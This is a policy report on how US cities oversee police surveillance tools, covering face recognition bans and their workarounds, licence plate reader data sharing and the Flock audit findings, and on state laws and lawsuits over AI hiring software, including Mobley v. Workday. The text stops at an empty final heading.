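Opponents criticized a remark by one of the mayor's staff, who told the Board that the measure would give police a one-year pilot period "to experiment". Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* said this would make residents guinea pigs. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that police could use untested and potentially dangerous tools on the public for a year without oversight.

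Trying a tool before making a final decision can be reasonable. Only a live trial showed Amsterdam that its welfare model was biased. But Amsterdam had decided beforehand what to measure, and its trial had an end. The San Francisco Administrative Code doesn't require the police to measure anything during the pilot year, and use of the tool becomes permanent if the supervisors do nothing.

The police say the technology has worked. In April 2025 the San Francisco Police Department (2025) said its new investigation centre, which uses drones, plate readers and cameras, had assisted in over 500 arrests. KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026) reports police figures showing that crime fell 25% in 2025 and another 20% in early 2026.

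This is weak evidence for Proposition E. An arrest that a drone "assisted" might have happened without it, and the police didn't need the measure to use plate readers, which had an approved policy from 2021. In Berkeley, which also requires council approval for surveillance tools, police recorded 12% fewer crimes in 2025 than in 2024. Crime can therefore fall sharply in a city that doesn't let police use new surveillance tools for a year before seeking approval. The comparison doesn't show that the tools are useless, because Berkeley has plate readers as well.

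By March 2026 the police were using the pilot rule for a tool listed as "Video Analytics with AI". The committee's entry for it gives only its name, a category and the department. Under the rules in place before Proposition E, residents could have read an impact report before the police started using the tool.

### Oakland, Seattle and San Diego

In Oakland, a standing Privacy Advisory Commission discusses surveillance tools in detail at monthly meetings and advises the city council. DeGroff and Cahn found that the commission rejected reports that lacked detail. In February 2020, it asked the police to amend a report on emergency drone flights that appeared to have broken the ordinance. It also sent the proposed drone policy to a special committee because of concerns about flights over large crowds.

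Oakland's council approved the drones in December 2020, after debates at three commission meetings. The police could buy only drones limited to the capabilities in the policy, and could not spend city money on them. At the same council meeting, Oakland banned police use of predictive policing and biometric surveillance. It had therefore changed one tool substantially and refused two categories within about three years of adopting its law. San Francisco's only comparable refusal is the face recognition ban in its original ordinance.

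Seattle's reviews are spread over several offices. Every quarter, the chief technology officer must publish and send to the council a list of the technology reviewed to decide whether the surveillance law applies, with reasons. This is a useful safeguard when a city classifies its own technology, because outsiders can challenge decisions they can see. The city has also published an assessment of the law's effects on different communities every year from 2019 to 2025, and its inspector general and city auditor review how departments use approved tools. Its index of these documents doesn't show whether the council refused, changed or dropped a tool as a result, so a resident would have to work that out from years of separate reports.

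San Diego's TRUST Ordinance requires review by a Privacy Advisory Board and approval by the city council. Like San Francisco, the city amended its ordinance after a backlog built up. The process has most clearly affected how police use approved tools. On April 17, 2025, the privacy board asked for more rigorous audits. Eight days later the police ordered quarterly audits of every tool, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025). In July they told officers to enter a full case number or other unique code, not a vague phrase, whenever they use a surveillance tool or database. San José had also found vague phrases in its plate reader searches.

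The San Diego police have an interest in describing the process as a success, and the auditors who checked compliance work for the department. But the department's report contains the kind of detail that San Francisco's lacked. It states that police took drones to 120 incidents in 2025 and recorded evidence at 85, and it lists the outside agencies that received helicopter footage. It also discloses that the drones observed demonstrations, which is close to what worried Oakland's commission. The report identifies no tool that the city refused or dropped.

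### Is approval a rubber stamp?

*Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, by Southerland, a legal scholar who wants to end police surveillance, is the most thorough evaluation of these laws. It draws on public records, news reports and conversations with people who carry out the laws, and looks closely at Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. Southerland finds that the laws make police surveillance more transparent when police comply, and offer some ways to restrict it. He also finds that the advisory bodies lack power and capacity, and that the process can become a formality. He finds "scant evidence" that the laws, apart from outright bans, have been central in stopping police technologies.

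Some activists think the laws make things worse. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which works with heavily policed communities in Los Angeles, and an allied group called Free Radicals argue that cities should abolish these tools instead of building a bureaucracy to manage them. As Southerland presents the objection, a review gives police a series of steps to complete, and they can then answer any later complaint by saying they completed them. For example, a San Francisco resident who objects to the Fire Department's drones can be told that the supervisors approved them in 2021 and that the department has followed its policy, even though the report behind that assurance was a single sentence.

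Southerland accepts much of this criticism but thinks it overlooks how the laws can help opponents of surveillance. The laws force police to disclose what tools they own and how they use them, and campaigners can use those disclosures to demand limits that the laws don't impose. He wants to use the laws as a "ratchet", with each restriction preparing the way for a stronger one. San Francisco's experience since 2019 counts against that hope, because Proposition E and the 2024 amendment mostly loosened the city's restrictions.

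Approval makes a tool more legitimate, which isn't necessarily a fault for people who don't share his goal. If a council has examined a drone programme, forbidden its use at protests and checked that the police obeyed, the programme deserves more trust. The criticism is right about councils that approve tools without this scrutiny, but they can't be identified by their approval rates. Two councils could each approve 50 tools out of 50, even if one first made departments rewrite 30 of the policies and the other changed none.

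The ACLU's model bill would help tell them apart, because it requires the council to publish each year how many requests it approved, rejected and sent back for changes. San Francisco publishes a summary of requests and the Board's actions, but a reader has to compare the drafts with the final policies to learn what changed. The documents are public, but nobody appears to have made this comparison for all 58 policies.

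Some of the effect may also come before any vote. Marlow reports that some police have rejected a tool internally because they knew the public reaction during a review would be overwhelming. The claim is difficult to check, because Marlow works for the organisation that wrote the model and a tool that police never proposed leaves little trace. It is plausible, though, as long as the review comes before police use the tool. San Francisco's police can now use a new tool for a year before they submit a policy, and by then they may have arrests to cite in its favour.

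## Face recognition bans and licence plate networks: rules for tools that others operate

A city can ban its own police from running face recognition searches, but the ban doesn't stop police in the next town from running searches for them. Officers in San Francisco and Austin asked other agencies for searches after their cities had banned the technology, and New Orleans police received live alerts from a private non-profit. Licence plate readers create the reverse problem, because the city has the cameras but hundreds of outside agencies may be able to search what they record, sometimes without the city knowing.

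### Asking the police next door

San Francisco's face recognition ban, part of its 2019 surveillance law, applies to every city department. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition on city software or devices, or information that comes from it. A department may still own a product with face recognition built in if it needs the rest of the product, can't delete the feature and doesn't use the feature. Staff may also receive a face recognition result from somebody else if they didn't ask for it and the department reports it.

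A lawyer could argue from the wording that the ban covers only results from the city's own software, not those from a search on a neighbour's computer. The ban also doesn't mention requests, so an officer who asks for a search and gets no match has arguably obtained nothing. The police department has taken the stricter view, telling officers in January 2021 that the ban covers results from "city or non-city entities".

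The San Francisco Police Department (2023) disclosed in a letter to the Board of Supervisors that two officers had made four requests for face recognition searches. Three went to an intelligence centre that serves state and local police, and one went to the police in neighbouring Daly City. The officers were investigating robberies, an assault and a stabbing. None of the searches returned a match. In the stabbing case, another San Francisco officer later recognised the suspect from an alert the department had circulated.

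The department promised better training, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors recorded that promise in a resolution. The first training session had not taken place until 14 months after the law took effect. That delay is a better excuse for the requests of May 2020 than for those of June 2021, which came about five months after the department had told all its officers about the ban.

In a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan (2024) counted at least five San Francisco searches, because one of the requests concerned two crimes. A police spokesman said the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department had faced no consequences from the city. He declined to say whether the department had disciplined the officers.

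Austin's council had tried to prevent this workaround. Its 2020 ban covers "information obtained" from face recognition as well as the technology itself, though the city manager can approve exceptions for imminent danger. But Austin officers received results from at least 13 searches by police in the suburb of Leander, who had access to Clearview AI and its database of billions of images from social media and other websites. In at least six of these cases, between May 2022 and January 2024, the Austin officers had explicitly asked for a search. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches.

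Some of Austin's requests appear to have produced matches, unlike San Francisco's, and at least two of the men identified were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared. One of them said he was innocent, though prosecutors also cited a matching tattoo and clothing. The Austin department said that nobody had authorised the searches and that it would review them.

These are small numbers for two large police departments over several years. Both would probably have run many more searches without a ban, so the bans may well have worked better than the headlines suggest. But the numbers are minimums, because the Austin documents cover only one suburb and many matches go undocumented. Police usually treat a match as a lead, not as evidence, so it often doesn't appear in the police report or court file, and the defendant may never learn of it. That matters because at least seven Americans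 had by then sued over wrongful arrests involving face recognition.

Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, described a subtler method. He said the police would send pictures of suspects to other forces in the region, some of which would run a search on their own initiative and send back a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because police also circulate pictures for ordinary reasons. The head of the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), which works with police across the region, confirmed that his analysts always pass on any lead they get. A city can't stop a neighbour from offering a name, and many residents wouldn't want it to in a murder case.

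When Pittsburgh passed its facial recognition ban in 2020, councilman Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing", since the city's police could still get searches through the state. A few months later, The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reviewed 17 such laws.

### New Orleans and the private network

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed face recognition only for searches in specific cases of violent crime, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Police were supposed to start with a suspect and look for a name.

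Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, had more than 200 cameras with face recognition at businesses and homes, and compared passers-by with lists of wanted people. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) describes an app that alerted officers' phones when the system found a possible match. The organisation had no formal contract with the city, according to Newser's *New Orleans is peppered with facial recognition cameras*. The city therefore had no purchase to review or contract to attach conditions to.

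San Francisco's law is better suited to this arrangement. It requires approval for any "oral or written agreement" under which an outsider regularly provides a department with surveillance data, so an informal understanding with a non-profit would probably need approval.

Live scanning also creates more opportunities for error than searching for one suspect. Suppose 200 cameras each capture 2,000 faces a day, and the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000 to somebody on the list. Police would get four false alerts a day, or about 1,460 a year. Nobody has published the real error rate in New Orleans.

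Police used the alerts from early 2023 until April 2025, when Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended them. A captain had raised doubts about their legality, and the Post had begun requesting records about two months before the suspension. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not allow live face recognition from a third party. Common Dreams reports that Kirkpatrick wanted the alerts off until she was sure that they met "all the requirements of the law and policies".

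Police and city officials credited the partnership with helping to reduce crime. Project NOLA claimed that face recognition had played a part in 34 arrests, according to eWeek, and that its cameras had cut gun violence by 80% in one very dangerous area. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *New Orleans AI surveillance cameras* sets that claim beside the murder rate, which fell 39% in New Orleans in 2024 and 23% nationally. The city did better than the country, but one year's figures can't separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that changed. The 34 arrests, made over a little more than two years, may have been important, but they are unlikely to explain much of the fall.

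Kirkpatrick's department opened an investigation into how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong. The city should have had these figures from the start. Police reports would not have supplied them, because most never mentioned the technology, according to *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition yet*.

In July 2025 the city council was considering Ordinance 35,137, which would have authorised the live system. An open vote is much better than two years of secret use, though the council would have been voting after the police had come to rely on the system. The suspension may not have held. In 2026 the ACLU reported that emails from a public records request suggested the live face recognition was still running, in violation of city law. Project NOLA owns its cameras and doesn't need the city's permission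 to keep filming. If a police chief turns off the app, the non-profit can still contact officers in some other way.

### How a plate search travels

A licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles, turns each plate into text and stores it with the time and place. The software may also record the vehicle's make, colour, stickers and dents. The system immediately compares each plate with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match. Police can also search the stored records later to see where a car has been.

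The second use is much more powerful when departments share their records. Flock Safety, whose cameras San José and San Diego use, estimates that about 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 6,000 communities use its products, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). A department can share its records with agencies it chooses, or with all of them at once through features called Statewide Lookup and National Lookup.

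If a detective in one town searches for a stolen van, and 600 departments have opened their records to that town, the search covers all 600 and adds an entry to each department's log, even in places the van never visited. Each entry usually lists the searching agency, the time and a stated reason. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that San Francisco's police found searches of their data that had simultaneously gone to between 531 and 763 other agencies.

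The regional centre NCRIC searched the plate records of Redwood City, a Californian city south of San Francisco, almost 800,000 times in two weeks, according to the Redwood City Pulse. That is about 40 searches a minute, which suggests that software ran most of them. Each search could have revealed where a local driver had been, so the total is a fair measure of how exposed the records were, though not of how many investigations concerned Redwood City drivers.

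### What the logs revealed

California law forbids police to share licence plate records with federal or out-of-state agencies. Many cities elsewhere promise the same in their policies. The table lists six cases in which access went beyond what a law, a policy or the city's own settings allowed. The Berkeley, Illinois and Mountain View cases come from *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), letters from Berkeley's official police oversight body.

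| Place | Who searched | Extent | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Other Californian police | About three weeks, from December 2023 | Police audit |
| Berkeley | Outside agencies giving "ICE" or "CBP" as search terms | Number not given | Police audit, July 2025 |
| Illinois | US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Number not given | State audit, August 2025 |
| Mountain View | Federal agencies, and over 250 Californian ones | About 600,000 searches by the Californian agencies | Police, early 2026 |
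| San Francisco | A regional centre, for federal and out-of-state agencies | 299 searches in about a year | Police audit, May 2026 |
| Pflugerville | 459 outside organisations | Nearly 1.6 million searches in six months | A resident, August 2026 |

Only the Illinois case clearly shows immigration agents using the system themselves. The state's audit found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access through National Lookup. In Berkeley, outside agencies entered the names of CBP or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in their searches, which suggests that local officers were searching on the agents' behalf. The federal agencies in the Mountain View case included the Air Force and the inspector general of a department that manages government buildings, neither of which had an obvious connection to immigration.

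San Francisco's case shows how agencies without permission to search police data can get it through one that has permission. The police chief, Derrick Lew, told the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) that the department had let NCRIC search its records. Analysts from the federally funded Western States Information Network then used NCRIC's access to run searches for federal and out-of-state agencies, reportedly without knowing that Californian law prohibited this. The department cut off both organisations' access.

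The police said that none of the 299 searches concerned immigration or reproductive rights, and Flock denied that federal agencies had searched the cameras directly, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026). Both statements may be true, but they don't establish what information left the city. Lew acknowledged to the commission that the department couldn't tell which searches had found a vehicle or what the analysts had passed on, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). Reporters had earlier found at least 19 searches marked as related to ICE, made when agencies outside California could search the city's records directly. Two civil liberties groups cited that finding in a letter to the police, quoted in Briefly's *EFF, ACLU to SFPD*.

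Improper searches are hard to find in a large log. The 299 searches made up 0.005% of the total, so the log must have had about six million entries. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had only about a 5% chance of finding even one improper search. Looking for the names of federal agencies is much more effective, and the reasons entered for the San Francisco searches did include them. But this method works only when people are honest or careless about their reasons, and it would have missed an analyst who typed "investigation".

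In Mountain View and Pflugerville, the problem was in the settings. Berkeley's oversight board reports that Flock had enabled a nationwide setting in Mountain View without telling the police, and that Statewide Lookup had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed. The police chief turned off all 30 cameras and said he no longer had confidence in Flock.

Jonathan Coffman, a council member in Pflugerville, a suburb of Austin, said that city staff checked the settings after the outside searches came to light and found that they did block statewide and national sharing. "It happened anyway," he wrote, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*. Flock's public page for the city listed 78 organisations with access, all in Texas, while the log contained 459, some of them in other states. Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside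 Searches Surface* (2026) reports that local police ran 5,078 searches in the same period, about one for every 315 by outsiders.

The discrepancy came to light because a resident, Sam Aly, requested the log under the state's public records law. The city had the log all along, but it had checked only the settings, which showed what was supposed to happen rather than what had happened.

### Who left and who stayed

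By March 2026, at least 42 jurisdictions had ended or paused their contracts with Flock, according to Berkeley's oversight board. NPR's *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts* gives a count of at least 30 cities since early 2025. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the 6,000 communities that Flock estimates it serves.

Texas cities and counties switched off many more cameras that autumn, though often for lack of money. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused state funding for Flock cameras, as the Texas Tribune was about to report that a state agency had spent at least $30 million on grants for them. Runnels (2026), in *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas*, reports that by late September cities and counties had unplugged at least 900 cameras, and 14 of those governments had dropped their contracts. That was about 7% of the state's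 estimated 13,000 cameras. Laredo plans to have its voters decide on the cameras in May 2027.

Dallas shows why the 900 isn't a count of cameras that cities rejected. Its police decided to cancel 321 cameras because the department had lost its state grant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding* (2026). But in a non-binding vote, all but three council members opposed a proposal to stop paying for Flock cameras, according to Cardona's *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras* (2026).

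Police generally want to keep the plate readers. Lew called them an everyday tool and gave them some of the credit for San Francisco's falling crime, including a 26% drop in vehicle theft in the year to mid-June. Laredo's police chief values them as a tool against cross-border criminal organisations. Pflugerville's chief, Willie Richards, praised the technology while the city was covering its 28 cameras. His objection was that the police needed to trust that their settings worked, and no longer could.

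When a city cancels its contract, its own records are closed to new searches, but residents who drive through the next town still pass that town's cameras. A small suburb may gain little privacy by cancelling if its neighbours keep their contracts. Its police also lose a tool that neighbouring forces still have, which makes it harder for one suburb to leave the network on its own.

### Berkeley's argument over the contract

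Berkeley, by contrast, was considering expanding its use of Flock in March 2026. Its police already used the company's plate readers and wanted to add fixed cameras, live video from private owners, and drones, all on Flock's platform. The city's oversight board received the proposed contract less than 27 hours before its own meeting and, after reading it, asked the council to delay the vote.

The board objected to several terms that the police department's reports on the technology had not mentioned:

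- Flock could upgrade the platform as it saw fit, without the city's consent. The board thinks a clause like this made the changes in Mountain View possible.
- Flock could keep and use "anonymized" versions of the city's data forever, even after the contract ended.
- Flock's liability would not exceed a year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme.
- Berkeley could leave early only if Flock committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days, or went out of business. Flock could leave if a scandal in Berkeley threatened its reputation.

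The $80,000 liability limit would leave the company with little to lose. If Berkeley had 600,000 unauthorised searches, as Mountain View did, the limit would be about 13 cents per search. Anonymising plate records also gives weak protection, because a car that leaves the same street every morning and parks at the same office is easy to identify without its plate.

The board's most useful proposal is that Flock should need written consent before it changes any feature that affects who can see the data. The board also wanted penalties outside the liability limit, a right to end the contract on reasonable notice, and monthly checks of the logs. Flock might agree to some of these terms, since it does negotiate with some customers. Oakland approved its own Flock contract only after obtaining significant amendments. Flock is much more likely to negotiate before a city moves its drones and cameras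 onto the platform than afterwards.

### The rules of 2026

Austin ended its Flock contract before it turned to a general rule for surveillance technology. In February, the Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026) directed the city manager to draft an ordinance on disclosure and council approval. The council passed the ordinance 10–0 on April 23, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a website that tracks council votes.

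Pflugerville followed in October by passing its SAFE Act, which covers AI, surveillance and data sharing (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*). The city had said that the policy would require council approval for high-risk systems such as plate readers, protect the city's data and pair software with accountable human judgement. The same week, Milwaukee's council moved to take control of how its police use Flock cameras (Jannene, 2026, *Council Moves to Take Control Of Police Department Use of Flock Cameras*).

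The most detailed text is *AO No. 2026-108* (2026), a proposal that three members of the Anchorage Assembly in Alaska introduced in August. In 2025 the Assembly approved an $11.8 million contract for a police centre that could receive up to 750 camera feeds. The contract included plate readers and two unspecified tools "at no additional cost". The proposal would require a vote on such extras, including free trials and contract renewals.

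Its other provisions read like a list of what had gone wrong elsewhere:

- City agencies could not join any outside surveillance network, whether to search other places' data or to offer their own. They could still exchange records in a specific case.
- Employees could not run a search for a federal or out-of-state agency without a warrant or other court order, even while serving on a joint task force.
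- If a vendor switched on a new way of sharing data, the agency would have to disable it where possible and tell the Assembly within ten days.
- Each search of stored data would need a valid case number and a written reason, and choosing a reason from a menu would not be enough.
- The municipal ombudsman or internal auditors would examine the logs and the sharing settings every year.
- The system would delete plate records automatically after 14 days unless police had saved them for a particular case or a legal duty required keeping them.

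The Assembly could suspend an agency's use of a tool after a serious violation, and people could sue for at least $10,000. The text forbids staff to "request" a face recognition search or its results, as well as to obtain them, which closes the gap in San Francisco's wording. The ban has exceptions for identifying missing people and victims of trafficking or child abuse.

But the proposal repeats one of San Francisco's mistakes. Agencies would have 120 days to list their existing tools but could keep using them during the Assembly's review, which would have no deadline.

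### Which rule closes which workaround

These cases involve four kinds of rule, and each addresses a different problem.

| Rule | Workaround it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Police run the tool themselves | Searches by a neighbour, alerts from a non-profit |
| Ban on obtaining results from others | Police ask somebody else to run it | Unsolicited tips, and requests that leave no record |
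| Limit on sharing data | Outsiders search the city's records | A permitted agency searching for a forbidden one, and settings that don't work |
| Independent check of logs | Hidden access through partners or faulty settings | Vague or false reasons, and access that the vendor doesn't log |

Austin had both of the first two rules, and its officers broke the second repeatedly. The city also needed someone to look for violations. It couldn't inspect Leander's searches, but its own officers' requests were in their email. In an afternoon, an auditor with a list of nearby agencies that use Clearview could have searched that email for messages to them.

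The last two rules depend on each other. San Francisco had a legal limit on sharing, but only a log check revealed that a trusted partner was breaking it. Without the limit, the check would have found the same 299 searches but no reason to stop them. The check should also be independent of both the police and the vendor. San Francisco's and San Diego's police deserve credit for reporting their own problems, but Pflugerville learned of its problem from a resident. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of citizens that reviews local government, looked at all 17 agencies in its county that run plate readers. Its report, *The Civil Grand Jury Calls on San Mateo County Law Enforcement Agencies* (2026), describes significant progress on controlling who gets the data but gaps in audits and oversight, the same combination Pflugerville had.

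Even an independent auditor has to rely on a log that the vendor produces, as San Diego's privacy board pointed out. Early deletion is the only one of these protections that doesn't depend on the log or on anybody's stated reasons, because nobody can search records that no longer exist. It would not have prevented the searches in San Francisco or Pflugerville, but under Anchorage's 14-day limit each search could have revealed at most two weeks of a driver's movements, apart from records saved for a case. However, police who learn of a murder more than two weeks after it happened would find no records from that day, unless some had been saved for another case. Cities can reasonably disagree about where to set the limit, but each should make sure the system deletes the data on time. Anchorage would require its police chief to certify this every year.

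## Which city rules states copied, and how higher governments limit cities

No state appears to have copied into law New York City's requirement for a published bias audit. Illinois, Colorado, California, New Jersey and Connecticut now have rules that apply to hiring software, but they rely on notices to applicants, record-keeping and liability for discrimination. The only bills known to have built directly on the city's law were introduced in New York's state legislature, and they did not pass.

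### What the states require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Software covered | Published audit | Notice to applicants | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | In force | Output is the sole or weightiest factor, or overrules another conclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | AI used in employment decisions | No | Yes | No |
| New Jersey | In force since December 2025 | Any hiring practice, including automated tools | No | No | No |
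| California, civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | Software that makes or helps people make employment decisions | No | No | No |
| California, privacy rules | Notices due from January 2027 | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | Due to start in January 2027 | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result | No | Yes | No |
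| Connecticut | Partly in force; notices start in October 2027 | Output is a "substantial factor" | No | Yes | No |
| New York State bills of 2024 | Not passed | Tools that assist human decisions | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a software score counts for 30% of a hiring decision and an interview for the other 70%. New York City's audit law doesn't apply, but Illinois's law does, and Colorado's very probably would. Connecticut's law applies if 30% is "substantial". California's civil rights rules cover the tool, but its privacy rules probably don't, because a person still makes the decision.

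Illinois and New Jersey rely mainly on disparate impact, the doctrine that an employer can be liable for a practice with discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. Illinois added AI to its civil rights statute, and New Jersey's civil rights agency included automated hiring tools in its general rules on disparate impact. A New Jersey bill introduced in 2022 would have required yearly bias audits, but neither it nor a successor bill seems to have passed.

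Colorado's first law, the 2024 AI Act, was much more demanding. It would have required companies to assess and manage the risks of "high-risk" systems and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, take active steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, less than three weeks later.

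Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act. An employer must tell applicants that it uses hiring software and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the software's part in the decision. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide only where it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not just defer to the software. This describes human involvement far better than New York City's rules do. Employers and their vendors must keep compliance records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give violators 60 days to fix a problem before doing so. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the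 law's January start.

Connecticut's SB 5 also does not require audits of hiring tools. It does set up a pilot programme for outside bodies that verify AI systems, described in ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. Its employment provisions impose neither risk assessments nor internal governance duties (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law*, the anti-discrimination changes took effect in October 2026, a year before the notices are due. Under these changes, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of AI, as Ogletree Deakins explain.

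California comes closest to requiring employers to examine their automated tools. Its privacy rules require larger businesses to assess the risks of automated decisions, though not to publish the assessments. Its civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case.

California has been less willing to add notice requirements by statute. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required notices for hiring and other decisions, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. The legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 947, in August 2026. It would stop employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act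 of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It would not regulate hiring. If Newsom signed it by his September 30 deadline, it takes effect in July 2027.

### Was New York City a model?

The clearest case of influence is a pair of 2024 New York State bills, S7623 and A9315, that would have corrected weaknesses in the city's law. Like the city law, they would have required an annual bias audit and a notice to applicants, but they also covered tools that merely assist a human decision. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024) describes this as an attempt to close the city's loophole for employers who give a manager the predominant role. The bills would also have let applicants sue both employers and vendors. Together, these changes would have addressed two of the city law's main weaknesses, although the description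 comes from a law firm, not the bills' sponsors.

Some of the wording in New York City's law seems to have spread more widely than its policy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a briefing for California legislators, describes automated decision systems as producing "simplified outputs", such as scores, classifications or recommendations, to "assist or replace" human decisions. This is too close to the city law's definition to be a coincidence, but both texts could come from the same earlier source, and the similarity doesn't show that California's legislators studied what happened in New York.

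States may also have influenced cities. Since 2020 Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. In 2021 the state amended the law so that employers who rely only on this analysis to decide whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they select and reject. New York City's council passed its hiring audit law a few months later.

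The stated reasons don't suggest that states looked at New York City's audits and decided against them. Colorado's governor worried about complexity and California's about overly broad duties, and neither is known to have cited New York. The city's law did give states little reason to copy it, since few employers had posted audits and the city had barely enforced it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the city began issuing fines in 2026, but names no employer or amount, and the city doesn't appear to have announced any.

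### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. He argues that a vendor whose software screens applicants acts as the employers' agent and is therefore also bound by discrimination law. Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, age, sex and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

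Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants can join. It reasoned that the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score and sort people. Workday can still try to show that the applicants' situations differ too much.

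On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply even to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its California headquarters. The ruling also strengthened the agent theory. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under California law Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first prove that its customers broke the law. New York's law left out vendors based elsewhere, but this theory covers them.

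It also covers disabilities, which the city's audits omit. Lin allowed a claim that the software screens people out using "proxy indicators" of illness, such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Suppose 40 of 100 applicants who have been seriously ill have a long employment gap, compared with 10 of 100 others. A tool that rejected everyone with a long gap would pass 60% of the first group and 90% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.67.

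In the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, on July 6, 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on the age claims. Whether job applicants can sue over disparate impact under the age discrimination statute could still decide much of the case, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees can. Workday has since answered a fourth amended complaint. No court has yet decided whether its software discriminated against anyone.

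The case has gone more than three years without a verdict, a long time for someone looking for work. Private suits also depend on plaintiffs' lawyers, and Lin said in January that evidence indicated the lawyers in this case had been "asleep at the wheel". Such suits are rare partly because many applicants don't know that software screened them, which also weakens the city's complaint system.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

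In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik used a different legal theory to sue Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from zero to five on their likelihood of success. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) relies on the federal law that governs credit reports and employment background checks. When a company compiles a report on someone for an employer, the law entitles that person to know about it, authorise it and dispute its mistakes. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's scores and profiles are such reports, so they don't have to prove that the scores are biased.

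According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*, the suit alleges that Eightfold scraped data on over a billion workers and filtered out low-ranked candidates before a person saw their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests two possible defences. The statute exempts information solely about a company's own dealings with the person, and it covers only companies that assemble information to supply reports to others. The first defence looks weak if Eightfold collected social media profiles and location data, but it would be stronger for a tool that reads only the application.

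Eightfold's case has moved from a California state court to a federal one and was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the theory since. The federal statute allows $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so a company could owe $1 million to $10 million for violations involving 10,000 applicants, compared with a maximum fine of about $500,000 for ignoring New York's audit requirement for a whole year.

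### What a lawsuit can uncover

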